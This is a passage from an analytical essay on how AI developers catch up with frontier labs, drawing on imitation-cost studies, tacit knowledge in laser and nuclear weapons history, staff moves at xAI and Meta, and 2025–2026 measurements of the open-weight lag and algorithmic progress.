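Economists have measured the cost of imitation in other industries. In *Imitation Costs and Patents*, Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner (1981) studied 48 new products from companies in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. Rivals had imitated 34 of the products, so the researchers could use actual costs and times. For the other 14, they used detailed estimates from the company that introduced the product. Mansfield later described the method and results in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*.

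On average, imitation cost about 65% as much as the original innovation and took about 70% as long. But for about half of the products, it cost either less than 40% or more than 90% as much, and for about half, it took either less than 40% as long or longer than the original. Rivals imitated 60% of the successful patented products within four years, and companies estimated that patents had raised the cost of imitating them by a median of 11%.

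A 35% saving is much smaller than the cost model gives for a follower of OpenAI with f = 0.3. To pay 65% of OpenAI's costs, a follower would have to repeat about 61% of its exploration. But Mansfield and colleagues also counted factories, equipment, and production and marketing start-up. An imitator has to pay for much of this however much it knows. If such costs made up half of the innovator's total, f = 0.3 would give exactly the 65% they found.

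The sample also included only products that reached the market, so it probably left out much of what innovators spent on projects they abandoned. OpenAI's $4.5 billion includes spending on such projects, and a follower saves money by avoiding them. For both reasons, copying may save more in language models than it did in manufacturing.

For about one product in seven, however, imitation cost at least as much as innovation, even though the imitations were no better than the originals. Often the innovator's long, specialised experience with similar products had given it know-how that its patents did not reveal and rivals could not easily get.

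## Knowledge that is not written down: lasers, nuclear weapons, xAI and Meta

The know-how that Mansfield's imitators could not get from patents is an example of tacit knowledge. The idea comes from Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-born chemist working in Britain in the mid-twentieth century, who wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, people learn to ride a bicycle by trying, not by reading a manual. According to Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Polanyi also had a political purpose. He opposed state planning of science, and thought that officials could not direct work that depended on skills only practising scientists had.

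If Polanyi was right, a follower could have a full description of a leader's method and still be unable to carry it out. Historians and sociologists have looked for evidence in cases where competent groups tried to copy something others had built.

### Copying a laser

In early 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, short for "transversely excited atmospheric pressure". Earlier gas lasers had not worked above about half an atmosphere, because at higher pressures the electric current tended to arc through the gas instead of spreading evenly. The laboratory prevented this by sending very short pulses of current across the laser instead of along it. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simplest version could build another in a few days.

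The sociologist Harry Collins studied how laboratories learned to build the TEA laser. For *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974), he interviewed staff at seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to, and at the five North American laboratories that had passed on the technique. Nobody he spoke to had succeeded using written sources alone, although several had tried. The successful laboratories had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or exchanged staff with one. Four of the twelve main transfers of information that Collins mapped involved someone moving between laboratories for a long period.

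The missing details could be ordinary. A circuit diagram shows that a capacitor connects to the laser's top electrode, but not how far apart the two should be. Collins recalled in Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge* that someone working from the diagram would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench. The lead between them would then be too long, and its inductance (opposition to rapid changes in current) would stop the laser from working. A visitor to a successful laboratory would have seen a metal frame holding the capacitor close to the electrode.

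The people with working lasers did not always know which details mattered. One laboratory gave others the equations for its curved electrodes and left them with the impression that the electrodes had to be machined very precisely. A British group found the machining impossible. Another British group filed the electrodes roughly to shape, and an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both lasers worked. Collins estimated that sharing the fact that rough electrodes worked would have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

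Visits often failed too. One group built what seemed to be an exact copy of a working laser, could not make it run, and gave up. Collins added in a 1985 book, *Changing Order*, that nobody had learned the technique from a go-between who had not built a laser, and that scientists could not tell whether they had the skill until they tried.

The learners lacked some knowledge that was secret rather than tacit. An informant can pass on a secret in a sentence, whereas a skill takes practice. The British universities competed with one another, and one scientist told Collins that he always told the truth "but not the whole truth". A scientist at the Canadian laboratory said that a published article never contains enough for a reader to repeat the work. Collins did find a later article with scale drawings and part numbers, but an American group that set out to follow it began by phoning its authors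 to check the measurements.

The evidence comes from a few laboratories, and Pinch (2013) questioned some of the conclusions Collins drew from his examples. But Collins later found a much longer delay in another field. Russian physicists had measured how slowly vibrations die away in sapphire, and Western laboratories took about 20 years to repeat the result, succeeding in 1999. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, attributes at least part of the delay to tacit knowledge.

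### Designing nuclear weapons

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that designing nuclear weapons also takes skill that nobody has fully written down. If all countries stopped designing them and the designers trained no successors, the skill would disappear. Anyone who wanted a bomb later would have to reinvent part of the work, even with the old documents. They called this loss "uninvention" and thought it might take about two generations.

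The article, which MacKenzie reprinted in *Knowing Machines* (1996), begins with the Los Alamos laboratory, where the United States designed the first nuclear bombs. When the laboratory opened in 1943, physicists already understood that bringing enough uranium or plutonium together fast enough would produce an explosive chain reaction. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, had thought about six people could solve the theoretical problems. The first plan provided for 38 scientists and assistants, but within three years the technical staff numbered about 3,000.

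Engineering took most of this effort. The plutonium bomb used implosion, in which a shell of explosives squeezes a core from all sides. The staff had to cast explosives without cracks or bubbles, set them off almost simultaneously, and find crucibles suitable for molten plutonium. They also lacked some plain facts, and learned only in 1944 that plutonium from reactors would start its chain reaction too early in the simpler design they had planned, which fired one piece into another. The growth of Los Alamos therefore shows that knowing the physics was not enough, but it doesn't show how much of the other knowledge they needed was tacit.

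MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. By the 1980s designers had computer programs of up to a million lines that simulated an explosion, but the programs left out some of the physics, so designers relied on judgement to decide when to trust them. A newcomer needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. By one estimate, the United States had only about fifty good designers in the late 1980s. One designer had tried to put everything he knew into a classified textbook but found he could not.

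Some of these people opposed a ban on nuclear tests, which gave them a reason to stress what computers could not do. But the laboratories' computer specialists, whom one might expect to defend the programs, did not claim they were sufficient either.

### Copying the bomb

Countries that followed the United States already knew that a bomb was possible, but they still took longer to build one, according to MacKenzie and Spinardi's approximate dates.

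| Country | Work began | First atomic test | Years taken | Direct contact with earlier designers | First hydrogen bomb test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | no | 1952 |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | no | 1953 |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | yes | 1957 |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | no | 1968 |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | 9 | no | 1967 |

The Soviet Union tried to copy the American plutonium bomb from documents. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked on the core at Los Alamos, had given Soviet intelligence a detailed diagram and description. The spies collected much more, and *Notes on Dark Sun* quotes a Soviet physicist who found about 10,000 pages of reports in their safes after the war. Yuli Khariton, who led the design work, first asked for 70 people but needed many times that number. He later said that Fuchs's information had not substantially reduced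 the experimental work, because his team had to repeat all the calculations and experiments.

Besides documents, Britain had more than twenty people who had worked at Los Alamos as part of its wartime mission, and some of them helped to write a manual from memory. They could list the bomb's parts and explain how it worked, but none of them knew how to make the crucibles for molten plutonium. The explosive charges shrank unevenly as they set, and the team filled the gaps with adhesive tape. By 1952 more than 1,000 staff were working on the weapon, whereas the original plan had been for fewer than 400 at the whole research establishment, including those working on reactors.

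Later programmes could buy equipment that earlier ones had to invent. Iraq bought furnaces, high-speed cameras and a press suitable for shaping explosives, and obtained relevant computer programs. By 1991, after about fifteen years, it still had no working bomb. MacKenzie and Spinardi blame a shortage of skilled people, although Israel had also bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981. American officials said that Pakistan took several years to master implosion even though China had given it a proven design.

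### Objections to the nuclear evidence

The length of these programmes is weak evidence about design skill because every country in the table also had to produce its own uranium or plutonium, which took huge factories. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that nobody knows how long the design work alone would have taken. Britain and the Soviet Union also had fewer resources than the United States.

The first test by each of these followers worked, which is surprising if the missing skill was so hard to acquire. The best-known failures came from Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, which opened in 1952 and whose cleared staff could read everything Los Alamos had written. Its first two bombs fizzled, and one left its tower standing. But Livermore had tried a new kind of core, so the failures are better evidence that original design is difficult than that copying is.

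Hydrogen bombs spread more easily. The United States took seven years to get from its first atomic bomb to its first hydrogen bomb. The Soviet Union took four, Britain five, China three and France eight. The American designers had spent part of that time on an approach that didn't work and had doubted that any would. Later countries knew that a hydrogen bomb was possible, and their designers had already learned a great deal from building atomic bombs.

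In a secret American study described in Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*, Livermore asked three young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from unclassified information. They produced a design, which suggests that much of the knowledge needed to design a bomb is published. But they did not have to cast the explosives or machine the core, which caused the British and Soviet teams most of their trouble.

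All this fits a modest version of the claim. Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge probably won't stop a weapons programme, but will make it fail more often at first, cost more and take longer. In Iran, for example, many uranium centrifuges broke apart, and the engineers eventually traced the fault to technicians who had assembled them with bare hands. A trace of sweat was enough to unbalance a machine spinning 60,000 times a minute or more. *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) estimates that Iran lost a number of centrifuges and probably some weeks finding this out.

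Carrigan also reports that Soviet weapons scientists did not leave en masse to work for states seeking a bomb after the Soviet Union collapsed, although Western governments had feared they would. Successful programmes mostly got their skilled people by sending their own scientists to foreign laboratories, often for training in civilian nuclear power, and then bringing them home. So a follower can acquire much of the skill from a neighbouring field.

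There is also some evidence that skill can be lost. When the United States paused testing in 1958, experienced staff left and the remaining designers trusted their computer programs more. A test after the pause showed that they had badly underestimated how ageing affected the weapons. But laboratories can adapt. *Repairing credibility* (Sims and Henke, 2012) describes how American laboratories worked to restore confidence in their knowledge after testing ended in 1992, relying more on simulation and smaller experiments. It is less clear whether those methods would be enough for a wholly new weapon.

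### Moving staff between AI companies

Nuclear weapons programmes tried to stop their experts from working for anyone else, but AI companies compete for each other's staff. California, where many of these companies are based, does not enforce most agreements that bar employees from joining a rival. Klyman and Piliero (2024) point out in *AI and the A-bomb* that governments have no monopoly on the chips, talent or know-how behind advanced AI. They count 51 notable models from companies in 2023 and two from governments.

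Anthropic is an early example of what experienced staff can bring to a new company. Former OpenAI employees, including Tom Brown, the first author of the GPT-3 paper, founded it in 2021. By that December it had published research using a model with 52 billion weights. Two months later, EleutherAI's less experienced volunteers released the much smaller GPT-NeoX-20B. Anthropic also had far more money, so experience explains only part of the difference.

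A new employee can tell a follower which ideas failed, information that is not in any product announcement. In the toy search at the start of this subject, that would shorten the list of ideas to test. The employee can also do the work and teach others by working alongside them, as visitors did for the laser builders. However, one person knows only part of a large project, as each member of the British mission at Los Alamos did.

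### xAI and Grok 3

Elon Musk announced xAI in July 2023. Its founding team had worked at OpenAI, Google, DeepMind, Microsoft and the University of Toronto. One member, Jimmy Ba, had co-invented Adam, a widely used algorithm for adjusting a model's weights. The company released its first model, Grok-1, in November 2023 and Grok-2 in August 2024.

xAI then built a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, called Colossus. The company says that it installed the first 100,000 H100-class chips in 122 days and doubled the total in another 92. It announced Grok 3 on 17 February 2025, 19 months after its own launch, and said that training had taken about ten times as much compute as Grok-2. An early version went to the top of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, and was the first model there to score above 1,400. The ranking measures what users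 like, which is not the same as ability on hard tasks, but xAI had clearly come close to the leaders.

Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3's training used several times 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly a hundred times what DeepSeek used to pre-train V3-Base. This is consistent with xAI using more compute to make up for less refined methods. It could equally mean that xAI had chips to spare and no reason to use less compute.

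xAI's case shows that a new company with enough money can assemble the necessary know-how in under two years. It does not show that know-how is unimportant, since xAI hired experienced researchers from the start and had trained two generations of models before Grok 3. xAI could also get help with the hardware from suppliers such as Nvidia. A developer that had the same chips but couldn't hire such people would be a better test of how much know-how matters.

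### Meta's Llama 4 and Muse Spark

Meta had more experience than xAI, and it had plenty of chips. After OPT-175B it built the Llama family of open-weight models, and in July 2024 its largest Llama 3.1 model was competitive with the best closed ones. In October 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company was training Llama 4 on a cluster of more than 100,000 H100s, about as many as xAI's Colossus then had.

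Llama 4 came out on 5 April 2025 and disappointed many users. Meta had entered a version of its Maverick model tuned for conversation in Chatbot Arena, where it took second place. The site then tested the downloadable version, which ranked 32nd, behind models that were many months old. Meta also postponed Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model.

Analysts at SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, wrote that Behemoth went wrong because Meta adopted some design choices without testing them properly and, partway through training, changed how the model divided work among its parts and switched its source of web data. They also wrote that rival groups pushed for different approaches and nobody decided between them. If this outside account is right, Meta lacked judgement about experiments, and management was part of the reason.

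Meta may also have lost skill when researchers left. Business Insider reported in May 2025 that only three of the 14 people named on the first Llama paper, from 2023, still worked there. Some had left to found or join Mistral, a French competitor. This resembles the loss MacKenzie and Spinardi described, though it happened over two years instead of two generations, and at a company that was still training models.

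Comparing Meta with xAI is complicated because the two companies had clusters of similar size but released models trained with very different amounts of compute. Maverick used 17 billion weights for each token and, according to Meta, trained on about 22 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, that is about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than DeepSeek used for V3-Base and under 1% of Epoch's figure for Grok 3. Maverick therefore ranked low partly because Meta chose a smaller model, which is cheaper to run.

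In June 2025 Meta agreed to pay $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and put Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new AI division. In an internal memo that month, Meta listed 11 new researchers, of whom seven came from OpenAI, two from Google DeepMind, one from Anthropic and one from a start-up. Many of them had worked on their former employers' leading models.

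The new division released its first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026, a little over nine months later. Artificial Analysis, which runs the same tests on many companies' models, placed it far above Llama 4 Maverick and close behind the best models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta said its new methods could reach Maverick's level with less than a tenth of the compute.

The timing of that tenfold gain fits the arrival of the new hires, but Meta might have achieved it by keeping up with other people's research. The whole field improved during the year, and a tenfold gain is within the published estimates of a year's catch-up algorithmic progress. Meta also changed its managers, rebuilt its training software and data, and kept buying chips. The recovery suggests that a rich company can repair a shortage of know-how in less than a year when it can hire from the leaders, although we can't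 tell from it how much the new staff contributed.

### What is hard to write down about training

Nobody has studied AI laboratories as closely as Collins studied the laser builders, but developers' own accounts suggest that choosing experiments is one of the areas where skill matters most. A team can run only a few large tests, so it has to guess which ideas to try, much as weapons designers had to ration nuclear tests. A list of ideas that worked helps less than it seems to, because it leaves out the dozens that sounded equally good but failed.

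Researchers also have to judge whether a result from a small model will hold in a larger one. Scaling laws predict a model's average error on text fairly well, but they are less useful for predicting particular skills. Some methods, like DeepSeek's reinforcement learning, work only in larger models, and others improve a small model but not a large one. A researcher who has seen many such cases can guess better than one who has only read about them, though perhaps not by much when the method is new.

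Engineers need a different kind of judgement when a training run becomes unstable. If the error suddenly jumps, the cause may be bad data, a faulty chip, a software bug or a learning rate that is too high. They have to decide quickly what to do, because each hour of delay costs money. The logbook for OPT-175B records many such decisions, but a reader can't always tell why the engineers made them.

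Mixing data may be the hardest skill to copy. Developers decide how much code, mathematics, web text and other material to include, when to introduce each, and what to filter out. The best mix depends on the model's size and purpose, and on what data the developer has. Much of this knowledge is secret rather than tacit, because a leading developer could publish its proportions, but a follower with different data would still have to work out its own.

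### Public guides and open code

Tacit knowledge does not stay tacit, and Dennis gives PCR, a method for copying DNA, as an example. At first, each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Manufacturers later built that skill into a machine, and now a laboratory needs only someone who has learned to operate it.

AI developers have likewise written down a great deal. Meta's paper on Llama 3 reported 466 interruptions, and their causes, in 54 days of training on about 16,000 chips. In February 2025 Hugging Face, the company that led BLOOM, published *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, a guide based on more than 4,000 experiments to dividing a training run among many chips. Sid Black and the other volunteers at EleutherAI had to work out much of this for themselves. The Allen Institute's logs and test suite for Olmo 3, and DeepSeek's list of failed approaches,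 also cover things that papers usually leave out.

Hugging Face went further in October 2025 with *The Smol Training Playbook*, which describes how its staff trained SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights. After about a trillion tokens of training, the team noticed that the model was scoring worse than it should have. They eventually found that the software for splitting layers across chips had given each chip the same random starting numbers, so they fixed the bug and started again. This is much the same kind of detail as the capacitor lead or the centrifuge gloves, and anyone can now read about it.

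The team caught the problem by comparing the new model with an older one it had trained itself, which a first-time developer would not have had. Despite the existing guidance, the team still needed about 161,000 chip-hours for experiments and debugging, compared with 276,000 for the main run. That ratio, 58%, is slightly above EleutherAI's for GPT-NeoX-20B and far below OpenAI's in 2024.

These guides mostly describe models well below the frontier. A reader who follows one will avoid many known mistakes at that scale, but larger runs cause problems that only the leading companies have met, and those companies publish less than they used to. Open code is limited too, because it contains fixes written for its developers' own chips and models, often without the reasons for them. A developer with different hardware may have to find other fixes.

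AI coding assistants also reduce the need for an experienced colleague. They can write the code for a training run, explain an error message and suggest likely causes of a fault, which is some of the help the laser builders got by telephone. They can do this even for a team that nobody at a leading company would talk to. When giving advice, assistants that learned from public text are most reliable on problems that someone has already described, so they help more with matching an earlier model than with fixing a fault that only the leaders have seen.

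## How fast followers catch up, as measured

Several groups have tried to measure how far behind followers usually are, which single cases such as Grok 3 and Llama 4 don't show. They compare the best open-weight model with the best closed one. This comparison is imperfect because OpenAI and Google also release open-weight models and Meta now releases closed ones. But most leading open-weight models come from Chinese developers with far less compute than the American leaders, so the gap between the two kinds of model gives a fair idea of how quickly others match a new capability.

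### Months behind

In October 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models lagged the best closed models by an average of three months. In May 2026, it repeated the measurement for the first five months of that year and found a lag of four months. Both figures use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. For each day, Epoch takes the best open-weight model released by then and finds the most recent date on which the best closed model was not clearly ahead of it. The lag is the time since that date.

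The result depends on what "clearly" means. Epoch recalculates the index many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counts an open-weight model as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 (April 2026) scored 151.6, above GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and slightly below Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025), but the uncertainty in each score is larger than that gap. If Epoch required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the average lag would be six months instead of four.

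Epoch also gives two reasons why its figure may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to public ones. And leading companies don't always release their best models, so the true frontier may be further ahead.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) puts the model's overall ability on par with that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older. GLM-5.2 trailed the stronger GPT-5.5 by much more on a private test than on a public one. On SWE-bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.0%. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite software tools in another programming language, they scored 41.7% and 78.0%. Z.ai had claimed that GLM-5.2's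 coding ability lay between that of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on PortBench it scored well below the older Opus 4.6. Tuning to public tests may explain part of the difference. PortBench may also be harder, which would leave more room for strong models to pull ahead.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how well models carry out cyberattacks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of this kind. The results also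 don't show whether a model stalls because it can't break through a particular defence or because it can't keep a long plan going.

Open-weight models from January to September 2025 had been six to ten months behind in AISI's earlier tests, so the gap in cyber ability had narrowed. AISI cautions that this doesn't show whether open-weight models will soon match the large jumps that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. Later measurements don't show the gap closing further. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October 2026 Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind on a separate index of cyber ability. It also reports a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning from photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

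*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), a personal web page, gives the shortest recent figure. It calculates that GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4 after 3.4 months on the Artificial Analysis index, an average of that company's tests.

| Measured by | Date | What the tests cover | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | general ability, from January 2023 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | general ability, from January 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
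| yaroslavvb | June 2026 | general ability, GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | general ability, GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | cyber ability, GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | short cyber tasks | 4 to 5 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | simulated network attacks, GLM-5.2 | almost 7 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | reasoning from photographs | about 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | cyber ability, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

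A lag of four to seven months is a reasonable summary for 2026, and the higher end is more plausible for long tasks and unfamiliar tests. All these figures measure the time between releases. They don't show when either developer finished training or how much the follower spent.

### How quickly the compute needed falls

The other measure of catching up is how much less training compute a follower needs than the leader did. In what MIRI calls the canonical paper on the subject, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that the pre-training compute needed for a given capability fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. MIRI's Aaron Scher looked at models from 2023 to 2025 and found that this kind of decline, called catch-up algorithmic progress, had been much faster.

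Scher combined Epoch's estimates of training compute with scores on the Artificial Analysis index, which at the time averaged ten benchmarks. For each of several scores, he listed the models that had reached it with less compute than any model before them. He plotted their compute, on a scale where each step is a factor of ten, against their release dates and fitted a straight line. If the line falls by 1.22 steps a year, the compute needed falls by a factor of 10^1.22, or about 17, each year.

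| Score reached | Models on the line | Period | Yearly fall in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 | March 2023 to July 2025 | 9-fold |
| 25 | 7 | July 2024 to July 2025 | 210-fold |
| 30 | 5 | December 2024 to September 2025 | 17-fold |
| 35 | 5 | January to September 2025 | 26-fold |
| 40 | 6 | January to September 2025 | 17-fold |
| 45 | 6 | February to September 2025 | 30,000-fold |
| 50 | 2 | August to September 2025 | 2-fold |

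The median of the slopes is a 16-fold fall each year. Scher also took an average weighted toward the scores he trusted more and got 57-fold, which he rounded to 60. His best estimate, which took other studies into account, was about 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

Without the line for a score of 45, the weighted average falls from 57-fold to about 25-fold. That line begins with Grok 3, which xAI trained with an enormous amount of compute. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with far less, and methods are unlikely to have improved tenfold in that week. A critic of Scher's analysis argued that catching up with an inefficient model such as Grok 3 differs from catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini, and that one number can't describe both.

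The critic first thought that Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B were responsible for most of the result. Scher reran the analysis without them and still got 44-fold for the average and 16-fold for the median, and the critic withdrew the claim. The broader complaint still holds, because the method gives anything from 2-fold to 30,000-fold depending on the score chosen. It can't give a precise answer, and Scher doesn't claim that it does. The median is the better guide because a few unusual models affect it less.

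### Two Qwen models, and what the tests miss

As a check, Scher compared two of Alibaba's models. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months later, took about 7.8 × 10²³, one-eleventh as much, and did better on the benchmarks when it reasoned before answering. If the compute needed falls 60-fold a year, an 11-fold saving should take 7.1 months, which is close to the actual gap.

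But the newer model uses more compute to answer each question. It generated about 60 million tokens to complete the Artificial Analysis tests, compared with 8.5 million for the older one, and Scher estimates that this cost $38 rather than $3.40. Higher running costs therefore offset part of the saving in training, but probably not the largest part, because the two base models, which don't use this kind of reasoning, were also very close in ability.

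Scher thinks running costs matter little for dangerous uses of AI because they are low compared with what many attackers could spend. He cites a study in which a language model produced working exploits for about $24 each. The critic replied that current models aren't yet capable enough for that argument to be decisive, and that running costs do matter for most useful work today.

The critic also pointed out that developers are more likely to have tuned later models to the benchmarks, and that more of the test questions may have leaked into those models' training data. Both would make catching up look faster than it is. The two still agreed that Ho and colleagues' threefold rate was too low for recent years, because it covered only pre-training and left out gains from distillation and reinforcement learning.

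### The forecasts for September 2026

DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released on 29 September 2025, scored 65.9 on the index and took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Scher used his estimate to predict that a year later the most efficient model to reach 65 would take about 1.9 × 10²³, one twentieth as much, with an 80% interval from 1.9 × 10²² to 1.9 × 10²⁴. The critic predicted about 3 × 10²³, one thirteenth as much, with a narrower interval from 6 × 10²² to 10²⁴.

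The date has passed, but nobody can score the forecasts on the current index because Artificial Analysis has changed its tests. By June 2026 the best model scored only 60 on the new version, according to yaroslavvb's page, so a score of 65 on it isn't comparable to 65 on the old one.

The ECI allows a rough check. Epoch AI scores DeepSeek-V3.2, the December 2025 successor to the model in the forecast, at 146.5 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, released in February 2026, at 144.9, a difference within the uncertainty. Epoch gives no compute figure for Qwen 3.5 Flash, but the model's name indicates that about 3 billion weights are active for each token. If Alibaba trained it on 18 trillion tokens, as it did Qwen2.5, training took about 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP. If it took as much compute as Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has a similar design, training took about 8 × 10²³ FLOP.

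Compared with DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, that would be a 5- to 12-fold reduction in five months, with seven months left before the deadline. Both figures are within the two forecasters' intervals. The central forecasts differ by a factor of 1.6, which is less than the error in most compute estimates, so even a proper test might not have shown which was more accurate. But a threefold yearly rate looks too slow if Qwen 3.5 Flash's benchmark scores reflect its real ability.

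### Where the savings come from

The causes of these savings determine who can use them. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that improvements to the learning algorithm itself have been modest, with less than a tenfold gain since 2018 apart from large gains from the transformer and the Chinchilla rule for balancing a model's size and data. It also argues that Ho and colleagues' threefold rate partly reflects growth in compute. The transformer's advantage over older designs increases with scale, so a developer that adopted it and then kept buying chips would seem to improve its methods every year.

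The essay illustrates this with nanochat, a small model that OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy trained for $73. It matches GPT-2, which had cost about $43,000 to train seven years earlier. The essay roughly breaks down this 600-fold saving into sixfold from cheaper hardware, fivefold from better learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from software that makes fuller use of the chips, and eightfold from better data. Excluding hardware, the gain is 100-fold in seven years, or a little less than twofold a year. The breakdown is by someone who has never trained a language model and did not check it in detail, but it shows that a large saving doesn't require a long series of new algorithms. Better data may have contributed the most, and a follower can download much of it.

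Epoch AI also thinks that better data explains much of the progress, but it estimates a higher overall rate of about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. It shares the doubts about fitting lines to a handful of models. As another check, it compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model that used about the same compute and scored far higher on a test of general knowledge. That comparison implies savings of two- to fivefold a year, not counting the large recent gains from reasoning.

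Together, the estimates make a rate of around tenfold a year plausible for a follower that can use published methods, good data and stronger models' outputs. The rate would be lower for algorithmic improvements alone, and perhaps much higher for a narrow skill that the follower trains for directly.

### What 809 models show about scale and know-how

Followers also differ in how well they use their compute. Mertens and colleagues tried to separate the effect of compute from the effects of shared methods and of each developer's own know-how. They used a regression, which finds the set of contributions that best fits the scores of all 809 models:

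ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β × log₁₀(C) + period + developer + model

Here y is the model's MMLU-Pro score, adjusted for lucky guesses, and C is its training compute. The left side is the log-odds of a correct answer. Log-odds make sense here because raising a score from 85% to 95% is harder than raising it from 45% to 55%. The period term is the same for all models released at about the same time, so it represents methods that everyone shares. The developer term represents know-how, data or other advantages that one company has across its models. The last term is the part of each model's result that the other terms don't explain.

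The estimate of β is 0.79, so multiplying compute by ten raises the log-odds by 0.79, enough to take a model from 50% to 69%. Dividing any other term by β converts it into powers of ten of compute. The period term rose by 0.69 between the first period (October 2022 to September 2023) and the last (July 2024 to March 2025). Since 10^(0.69/0.79) is about 7.5, a developer in the last period could match a model from the first period with about 7.5 times less compute.

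That averages about 3.5-fold a year between the two periods, close to Ho and colleagues' figure. But the middle period's term was already 0.70, so the regression shows no shared progress after that. Some later improvements may be counted in the developer and model terms instead.

Developers differ greatly in how efficiently they use compute. DeepSeek was 2.3 times as efficient as the small developers, and Microsoft was 60 times as efficient. Mertens and colleagues count good datasets and teacher models as part of this advantage, so it includes distillation as well as secret methods. Even within one company, the most efficient tenth of models were at least 41 times as efficient as the least efficient tenth. This suggests a follower can know a company's methods and still get a poor result.

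Mertens and colleagues studied the frontier by comparing the best model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best of the last, GPT-4.5. The score rose from 30% to 85%, or 2.5 in log-odds. Compute contributed 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and the change of developer 0.3. The model term subtracted 1.3, meaning that GPT-4.5 did worse than its compute would predict. The compute needed to score 15% fell 50-fold among the major developers, with shared methods and company know-how contributing about equally. These results are the basis for the claim that scale explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier and that know-how matters more below it.

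### Problems with the compute figures

Some of the compute figures behind this result look wrong. Mertens and colleagues used an outside website's estimate of about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP for GPT-4.5. According to Epoch, OpenAI trained the model on at most 100,000 H100 chips for at most 165 days. Even at each chip's full standard speed of 989 trillion operations a second, that comes to 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and real runs achieve well under half of full speed. An overestimate would also help explain why GPT-4.5 looked so inefficient. The conclusion still holds, because scale would account for about 2.1 of the 2.5 even with a tenth of the compute.

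A second error matters more. To address doubts about such estimates, Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without them, which left DeepSeek-V3 as the best model. They give its compute as 10^25.8 FLOP, which is what the weights-times-tokens formula gives for all 671 billion of its weights. Only 37 billion are active for each token, so the true figure is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 18 times less. With that figure and the same β, scale accounts for only about a quarter of the improvement from Llama 2 70B to DeepSeek-V3. This calculation is rough, because correcting every model that uses only some of its weights for each token would also change β. It suggests that OpenAI advanced through scale and that DeepSeek followed mostly through better methods and data.

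The data are also limited in that they end in March 2025 and exclude ten reasoning models, including o1, because there were no figures for the compute they use when answering. When Mertens and colleagues added those models, scale mattered somewhat less at the frontier, though it remained the largest factor. Most of the 809 models are modified versions of about 211 base models, so they provide less independent evidence than 809 unrelated models would.

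### Can copying make up for ten times less compute?

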